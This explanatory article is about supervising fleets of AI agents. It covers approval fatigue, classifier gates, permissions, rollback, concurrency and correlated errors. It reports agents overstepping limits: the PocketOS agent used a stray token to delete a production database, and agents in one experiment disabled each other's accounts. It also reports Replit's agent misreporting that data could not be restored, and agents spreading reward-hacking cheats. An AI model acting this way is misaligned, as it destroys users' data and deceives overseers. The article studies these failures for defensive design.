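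People look more closely at finished work, but their scrutiny may decline there too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people on public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months.

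The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was right. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of the code, but they found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a steady rise in approvals but not the expected decline in the language of reviews, so the rise in approvals is better established than the loss of attention.

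Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same study, experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each step. That can work well during the day, but nobody is there to interrupt a fleet running overnight.

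### Fewer gates, better chosen

One response is to ask people to approve fewer, more important actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which rules block some actions, automatically allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Kam's team treats product decisions similarly, giving more scrutiny to "one-way doors", which are hard to reverse.

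A supervisor can save a lot of time by approving only the tool calls that are likely to be irreversible. If a hundred agents make a hundred calls each, approving every call at ten seconds apiece would take almost 28 hours. If about 80 of those calls are likely to be irreversible, the supervisor could spend three minutes on each, long enough to look up what the command will affect, and finish in four hours.

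Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. But people often reject a plan because they want something done differently, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. The approver also needs to know the system. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, which studies how companies deliver software. DORA found that approval by boards outside the team making a change delayed changes without reducing the share that failed.

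Another model can take over routine approvals. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check, and sends most other actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. A fast first pass flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second pass over the flagged actions reduces that to 0.4%.

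In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so adding their review after the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The classifier did somewhat worse on a small set of 52 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what their users wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Willison points out that even a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through. If a fleet attempted 20 such commands a day, about two would get past it.

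After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts a person for a decision. If nobody is available to respond, it ends the run. A supervisor process should send these cases to a person, because automatically restarting the worker would reset both counts.

Cursor also uses a classifier, and says about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Some of its business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a chat can contain many actions.

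Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Many changes made by a fleet that patches or restarts servers are high-stakes. The poor results for fresh testers suggest that an approver needs more than the text of a command. A useful request would list the affected machines, link to the evidence and explain how to undo the change. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether people catch more problems when requests are rare and include this information.

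A company can at least check whether its approvers are reading the requests. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal for letting agents turn repeated work into fixed routines, proposes recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a request and how often they open the evidence. Someone who approves every deletion within two seconds isn't reviewing them. A team could also repeat Anthropic's experiment by planting fake requests that do nothing if approved. It should use them sparingly, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

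### Extending autonomy step by step

A team doesn't have to choose one arrangement for good. It can start with close supervision and loosen it for one kind of action at a time. For a fleet that restarts faulty servers, the steps might be:

1. The agents run silently alongside the engineers and record what they would have done.
2. The agents recommend a restart, and an engineer carries it out.
3. The agents restart a server once an engineer approves.
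4. The agents restart web servers unattended, but still need approval for databases.

Cursor's security agents followed a similar path, from private comments to blocking changes.

*Making Agents More Consistent* requires a person to authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy after seeing exactly what would change, and the agent never sets its own level. Reducing autonomy needs no permission and can happen automatically when a safety rule is triggered, or when silent comparison runs, which continue after an increase, keep giving different answers. Making reductions easier than increases is sensible because an unnecessary reduction mostly wastes some of the engineers' time.

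The silent stage can take a long time. If an agent handles 300 separate cases without a serious mistake, a team can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below 1%. At 50 restarts a week, that takes six weeks. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such cases, or more than a year, and a new model version may behave differently enough to make the old record unreliable. A team can therefore let an agent perform common actions without approval fairly quickly, but may never have enough evidence to do the same for rare and dangerous ones.

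Agreement with the engineers is also an imperfect test. The engineers may be wrong, and a silent agent doesn't carry out the restart it would have made, so the effects can't be observed.

In the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko trusts agents with triage and initial analysis but wants people to verify autonomous execution, unfamiliar incidents and final decisions.

### What national cyber agencies ask for

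Governments also recommend gradual adoption in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They should introduce agents in phases, increase autonomy gradually and withdraw it after failures. A person should approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews them.

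The first recommendation, read strictly, rules out an unattended fleet that patches important production systems. One of the guidance's warning examples is a patching agent with too much access. An insider asks it to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. But the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work, because the rules on approving high-impact actions would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

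The guidance also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. Groth's lead agents select the questions that reach a person, which fits poorly with that rule. A classifier is a less clear case, because a model judges each action but people write the rules it applies.

The agencies set no limit on how many agents or approvals one person should handle, but they want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. If 200 agents each referred one case overnight, and each case took four minutes to resolve, the engineer arriving in the morning would have more than 13 hours of work.

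## Permissions and actions that cannot be undone

People can check only a small part of what a fleet does, so some wrong actions will get through. The damage they do is limited by the blast radius, which is the most that one wrong action, done once or repeatedly, can damage before someone stops it. Suppose a worker clearing a full disk picks the wrong folder. If its credential works only on that server's log folder, it can destroy some logs. Even with the same instructions, a worker with an administrator's credential for the whole cloud account can delete the payroll database by making the same mistake.

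A credential, such as a password or an access token, determines which requests a system will accept from the agent. The interface determines how an accepted request is carried out, such as whether a deletion takes effect immediately or after two days. An instruction like "never delete anything in production" makes a bad request less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if the agent makes the request anyway.

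People who use agents often can't tell these protections apart. Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 public incidents with coding agents in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*. The users had relied on enforced rules, written instructions and the agent's past behaviour, and treated them as one boundary. In 17 incidents, the control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered. One user's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular tool, so they never loaded when it edited files through shell commands. In three incidents, the user had understood an enforced control correctly and it failed anyway. One of these users had 14 rules against dangerous commands, all listed as active, and the agent still deleted a branch of the code twice. No report described a user noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 incidents the user noticed only after the damage. Yan chose incidents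 with detailed records, so the counts don't show how common each kind of failure is.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account of Friday 24 April 2026:

1. Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test copy of the system.
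2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It needed an access token for this and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database.
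5. Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says it also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the website didn't make clear which to choose. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens mostly limited where a token worked, not what it could do. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume,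 but it could presumably still have deleted a staging volume.

Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly had none. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through a direct request, apparently without an agent involved. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that there was no grace period. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour grace period to direct requests.

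The agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion. The agent afterwards quoted a system rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. The rule's purpose obviously covered deleting a volume, but its wording applied only to commands in git, the program that keeps a project's version history, and the agent had deleted the volume through a web request.

### Other deletions

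In July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the product. Fortune reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but apparently nothing in the software enforced it. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from production ones.

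In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes losing a course platform in February 2026. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had Claude Code add a new website to the platform's existing setup, against the agent's advice to keep them separate. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform started building everything again.

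Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied over the old state file. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and then ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state file. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

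AWS had an incident of its own in December 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, as summarised by The Decoder, four people said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. Amazon says the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and was caused by user error. It also denies a second incident that the newspaper reported.

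Such accidents still happen with newer models. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a production database for a test one and destroying it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* suggests that agents also cause such damage outside programming.

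These cases mostly involved a single coding agent, often with its user close by. Running many copies would make rare accidents frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 10,000 leads an agent to delete something important. A developer who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see this about once in three years. A fleet of 500 workers that each finish ten tasks a day would average one such deletion every two days. If the whole fleet can read the file with the stray token, any worker can use that token. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but a company that leaves its fleet running overnight might not discover a deletion until morning.

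### Whose fault it was

In a statement to The Stack, AWS describes its own case as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and AWS argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The other cases give this view some support, because tighter access or a delay before deletion would have prevented most of the losses, and the Railway customer who lost a volume earlier in April did so without an agent.

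The other view is that agents create a new risk because they look for a way around an obstacle. An ordinary script normally stops and reports a credential error, but the PocketOS agent found another credential. Grigorev's agent wrote that it could not finish deleting the duplicates one way, then switched to the command that destroyed everything. In one of Yan's incidents, a failed attempt to move files fell back to a command that deletes them. The PocketOS incident is the hardest to reconcile with AWS's view, because nobody gave the agent that credential for its task or asked it to delete anything.

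The agents' own explanations are weak evidence for either view, because a model writes them after the action and they may not describe what caused it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored.

To test the two views, researchers could give many agents the same task, leave an overly powerful token within reach, and block the normal route in half of the runs. If the agents used the token much more often when blocked, that would support the second view. Giving engineers the same task would show whether agents do this more than people. Another version could clearly label the target as production. If the label stopped the agents, the problem would be that they had mistaken one environment for another.

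Anthropic did something similar after incidents in its own cybersecurity exercises. It edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that these exercises favour persistence and working around obstacles, so the result is weak evidence of how a fleet clearing disks would behave.

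Companies could get more relevant evidence from their own logs by counting how often an agent stops, asks for help or tries another route after a system blocks one of its requests. In the AWS case, the internal review that the *Financial Times* mentions would presumably show what the engineers asked Kiro to do and whether anyone approved the deletion.

If the fault lies only in the permissions someone gave the agent, correcting them is enough. If agents also look for other ways in, the company has to secure every credential they can reach, including any in a forgotten file. After PocketOS, a company planning a fleet should assume that agents do look for other ways in.

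### Limits outside the agent

The table lists limits that work whatever the agent's instructions are.

| Limit | A failure it would have stopped | A failure it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | PocketOS, if the token had worked only for web domains | The course database, because the job required permission to delete things in the account that held it |
| Separate identities for reading and writing | The course database, if the agent could only list the duplicates for Grigorev to delete | PocketOS, because the agent found another token |
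| Delayed deletion | PocketOS, because Crane noticed within minutes | A worker that overwrites customer records instead of deleting them |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | The permanent loss that Grigorev feared when the backups disappeared | The AWS interruption, because a backup doesn't keep a service running |
| Dry runs | The course database, if Grigorev had seen the list of what the last command would destroy | Grigorev's duplicates, because the agent ran a dry run and went ahead before anyone had studied the list |
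| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike's faulty update | PocketOS, because one request destroyed the only production database |
| Tested rollback | The confusion at Replit, because Lemkin would have known that the data could be restored | An email to the wrong customer |

A supervisor process can issue a new credential for each item of work and cancel it when the worker finishes. Tomašev and colleagues recommend limiting access to the duration of a task and to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a table. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent should pass on only the access that part needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that limiting access by task is more practical for agents than for people, because a program can read the agent's task and work out the permissions from it. It argues that an agent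 can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. But the PocketOS agent used a token it hadn't been given, so a team also has to keep stray credentials out of the workers' sandboxes.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that each boundary needs its own decision. For example, permission to read a document doesn't have to include permission to send it anywhere.

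According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), such detailed control is still uncommon, and users tend to grant too much access. One reason is presumably that narrow permissions lead to refusals, which interrupt the work. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access control system for agents that treats refusals as normal. After a refusal, the agent can ask a person for access, skip the action, or use a mode that grants the missing permission automatically. Skipping is the sensible choice in an overnight run, because nobody is there to answer and automatic grants would defeat much of the purpose of limiting access.

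Separate identities suit triage particularly well because triage agents mostly read. A different worker with write access and an approval gate could make any change they recommend. But write access covers both adding a label and deleting a database.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes by how far someone can undo their effects, given the details of each request. In all 29 recorded runs where they could trace an attack to a harmful action, their program required approval for that action. A simple read/write rule caught 18. Their program added only nine approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The class labels are less certain, because an AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 tools and only 75 matched the originals.

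Delayed deletion works only if someone notices in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour wait would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company that first noticed a missing archive on Monday would be too late. For a fleet that runs over weekends, a week is safer and mainly requires more storage. The workers' credentials also shouldn't allow them to shorten the wait.

Grigorev has since made backups that Terraform doesn't manage and turned on deletion protection, but a command can still switch the protection off, so a fleet's workers need credentials that can't change the protection or reach the backups. Grigorev also has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup can be restored, but it wouldn't reveal that a worker had been corrupting addresses for a week.

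A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. It only helps if someone reads the list and the command then makes exactly those changes. With hundreds of workers, an ordinary program can check the lists first. It could reject any list that includes deleting a database or more than five other items, and send that list to a person.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems designed for rollback from the start. SagaLLM prepares in advance an action to reverse each step, and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS makes repairs in small groups of actions, saves a checkpoint for each group, and undoes the group if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments were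 even rarer.

Even with a saved copy, rollback gets harder as other people keep working. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what the system had saved and what had changed since. If a worker damages a price list on Monday and someone restores Sunday's copy on Thursday, the restore also erases every legitimate change made in between. A rollback test should therefore include some changes made after the copy was saved.

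### Staged rollout

A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines first and to more only if those stay healthy. Without one, the number of damaged machines is roughly the number changed per minute multiplied by the minutes it takes to notice the fault. If a fleet changes 200 machines a minute and someone notices a fault after 15 minutes, it has damaged 3,000 machines. If it had changed a first batch of 50 and waited 30 minutes before changing more, it would have damaged only those 50.

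The half-hour wait costs little even for an urgent patch. In the earlier example of a flaw under active attack, the chance of a $1 million breach was 0.05% an hour, so waiting half an hour costs $250 on average.

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was not tried on a first batch of machines. No AI agent was involved, but the update changed machines far faster than most fleets of agents could. CrowdStrike's security software receives new detection rules several times a day. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released a bad set of rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and corrected it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That averages about 109,000 devices a minute over the 78 minutes before the correction.

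Correcting the rules didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the Windows crashes to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 values, and the program that read them, which received only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific 21st value, and the program crashed Windows when it looked for that value. CrowdStrike now releases such rules to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each.

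A first batch would probably have exposed the bad rules quickly, because the crash came the next time Windows sent a certain kind of notification. But the mismatch dated from a software version released in February and had gone undetected through testing and several live releases of earlier rules. Staging those releases would not have revealed it, because none of them used the 21st value.

Faults can also go unnoticed in a fleet's first batch. Suppose the fault in the earlier example takes two hours to appear. The first 50 machines look healthy after 30 minutes, so the fleet carries on at 200 machines a minute. When the fault appears on the first machines 90 minutes later, the fleet has changed another 90 × 200 = 18,000. Slower later stages would reduce that number.

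The first batch also has to resemble the rest. If a patch breaks only one old type of server, and that type makes up 1% of the machines, a random batch of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no servers of that type (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A second batch of 500 would almost certainly include some. Better still, the team can put at least one server of each type in the first batch.

A worker can't stage a rollout by itself, because it handles one machine and has no information about how many others the fleet has already changed. The supervisor process or the release software has to delay changes to the remaining machines until the first batch passes its checks. Otherwise 200 workers can each follow a careful procedure on their own server and still break all 200 within a minute.

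## Failures that come from running many agents at once

A fleet can also fail when every worker does its own job correctly, because workers change the same systems without information about each other. They are usually copies of one model, so they also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Collisions

A supervisor process can easily stop two workers from taking the same alert, but it may still give them different alerts about the same server. One worker might be moving a database's files to free up disk space while another restarts the database because it is slow.

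In the simplest collision, which *S-Bus* (2026) defines formally, two agents read the same version of a record and each write back an edited copy without checking the record again. If both were adding a line to a customer's notes, one line is lost. *S-Bus* points out that three common agent frameworks have no rules about which agent may write to shared text.

Giving each agent its own area to write in doesn't solve the problem. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs under common management. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, running the same version as the original. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, so the copy was not on its list. B then read the faulty version number and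 built the copy from it, and about two seconds later A repaired the original.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and would have started taking customers' requests at the next release. The agents never wrote to the same thing, and the copy would have had the right version if they had run one after the other, in either order. Agent A saw the copy in its final check but judged it to be outside the task.

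### The DynamoDB outage

In October 2025, a collision disrupted much of Amazon's cloud in one region for over 14 hours. It involved conventional automation, not AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to an entry in DNS, the internet's address directory, that programs use to find a database service called DynamoDB. One program regularly wrote a plan listing the machines that should receive requests. Three identical programs, here called updaters, independently put these plans into effect, so that the system would keep working if one of them failed. The collision happened in four steps:

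1. One updater checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another updater put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed updater, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and the entry lost all its addresses.

The automation couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand. New connections to DynamoDB in the region failed for more than two and a half hours, and services that depended on DynamoDB had problems until the next afternoon.

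The updater's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the updater acted on it. Repeating the check at the moment the updater wrote its changes would have stopped the old plan from replacing the new one. The delay between checking and acting can be much longer for agents, because a worker may read a server's status and then spend several minutes on model calls before changing anything.

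### Locks and version checks

A lock reserves a server or record for one worker until it finishes. Databases hold locks for milliseconds, but agents can hold them for minutes while other workers wait. Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten workloads designed to make them interfere with each other. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after another, and they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, meaning that they waited for each other indefinitely.

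The main alternative is to let agents proceed and discard an agent's results if something it read has changed. This approach was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because each conflict meant redoing minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues' own system instead notifies an agent of the change and lets it decide which steps to redo. It was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, used 15% more tokens, and came within 5% of the same correctness. But it needs a prepared way to undo each kind of action, and it relies on the agent's judgement. In 5% of trials, a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered.

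A fleet can also check for changes just before each write. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, by forcing a change between the agent's read and its write. A version check, which refuses the write if the record has changed at all, stopped every unsafe write in the main test. It also stopped 80% of the writes that were still safe, for example when the only change was to an audit field.

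Checking the condition that makes the action safe, such as "this backup has passed validation", stopped the same unsafe writes without blocking any safe ones. But someone has to list the right conditions, and when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list didn't cover, all five got through. The program around the agent should also record the version number, because when small models supplied it, 4.9% of decisions resulted in unsafe writes.

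Running many agents at once can also cause errors in agents that only read data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports that 3% of runs of a triage workload still produced outdated results when the protection checked only write operations. The paper acknowledges that it can't show how common such errors are in real deployments.

Locks and checks don't help when the workers' instructions conflict. If one worker had to free up disk space and another had to keep 90 days of logs, a lock would only make them take turns undoing each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language and didn't know about the others. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they disabled each other's accounts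 and repeatedly killed each other's processes.

In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to stop, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The agents had administrator rights, which clearing disks shouldn't require.

### Overload, duplicated work and cost

When a shared service fails, it can interrupt many workers, which may then all retry at the same time. Doubling the delay after each failure, as Symphony does, doesn't prevent this by itself, because workers that fail at the same time still wait equally long. Adding a random amount to each delay spreads out the retries.

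AWS had a similar problem after it repaired DynamoDB. The program that manages its physical servers had lost its leases, the temporary claims that let it control each server, and tried to renew them all. There were so many renewals that they timed out before finishing, which added more renewals to the queue. The program made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program. It recovered about three hours after AWS fixed DynamoDB. AWS has since said it will limit incoming work in a related system based on the queue's length.

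Agents can overload a service even when nothing has failed. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. Most of these requests would have been prevented if the queue had limited each worker's request rate.

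Duplicated work is easier to avoid, because the supervisor process can assign each worker a separate area. Anthropic compared agents that worked independently in assigned areas with 45 agents that chose their own targets and discussed them on a forum. Both groups looked for security flaws in open-source software. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million. But about half of the 266 were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company that wants to find as many as possible might run both kinds.

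Communication also uses more tokens as the fleet grows. In an example from *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026), five agents each take 50 steps and receive the same 8,192-token plan at every step, which uses about two million tokens. With 200 agents, it would use 82 million. Parakhin proposes resending the plan only if it has changed since the agent last read it, which saved 84% to 95% of the tokens in simulations.

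Agents that can start other agents may do so indefinitely. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep delegating a task to new subagents until they reach a time or depth limit. Only a spending cap on the whole fleet prevents this, because each new agent gets its own allowance.

### Correlated errors

Suppose 500 workers each handle one server, and each has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong folder on a given night. If their mistakes are independent, the fleet damages about five servers a night and almost never more than 15. If the mistakes are perfectly correlated, it damages all 500 servers on about one night in 100 and none on the other nights. The average is five servers a night in both cases, but a company can routinely restore five servers, while having to restore 500 at once could shut it down.

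Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. Shared instructions have a similar effect. If a runbook wrongly lists a folder as containing only temporary files, every worker that follows it will delete the folder. Shared memory can spread one worker's mistake to all the others, as when Kiro's lesson store passed raw ticket comments to later agents as advice.

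Correlation also weakens review. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If the misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is:

0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% of faults. The second reviewer then cuts the missed faults by 45%, rather than the 90% expected if the misses were independent.

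Researchers have measured this correlation, though not for reviewing patches or alerts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families.

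The table applies these values to the two reviewers.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both reviewers miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.34 (different families, *SynthAVE*) | 41 |
| 0.39 (nine models, Kohli) | 45 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.53 (same family, *SynthAVE*) | 58 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100 |

On these figures, using a reviewer from a different family prevents about 17 of the 58 misses. That helps, but independent reviewers would prevent far more. Adding more reviewers doesn't help much. Kohli calculates that the nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and that even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth fewer than three.

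The correlation for security faults could be higher or lower. Kohli's sentences were often ambiguous, and the models disagreed with the majority about a third of the time, far more than the 10% in the example. On the other hand, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models have become much more accurate since then, so mixing them may now help less.

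### Mixed models as reviewers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested mixed reviews more directly, using 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

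*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is more discouraging, and it includes recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. Ten models reviewed 2,180 pieces of code that the same ten models had written, half of them correct and half wrong. Seven of the reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three accepted less of it, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. When a reviewer saw a correct and a wrong version by the same model, it accepted the correct one and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of cases. The wrong versions came from agents that had built on false assumptions, and such errors are probably harder to spot than ordinary bugs.

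*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that if an agent misunderstands a task, its tests will confirm the misunderstanding, and a separate testing agent can pick it up by reading the first agent's code or explanation. In the invoice example, a reviewer who reads "fixed the invoice page" may never think of the phone app. A team can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer only the original report and asking it to write tests before it sees the fix. The extra model calls cost little compared with another bad patch.

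### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to work around tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

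Some agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, with each solution marked as accepted or rejected. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments, so small differences between them don't mean much.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
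| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting a cheat therefore isn't enough if other agents can still read it, because they can see a method that passes the test even if it is labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the record, but didn't test this. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

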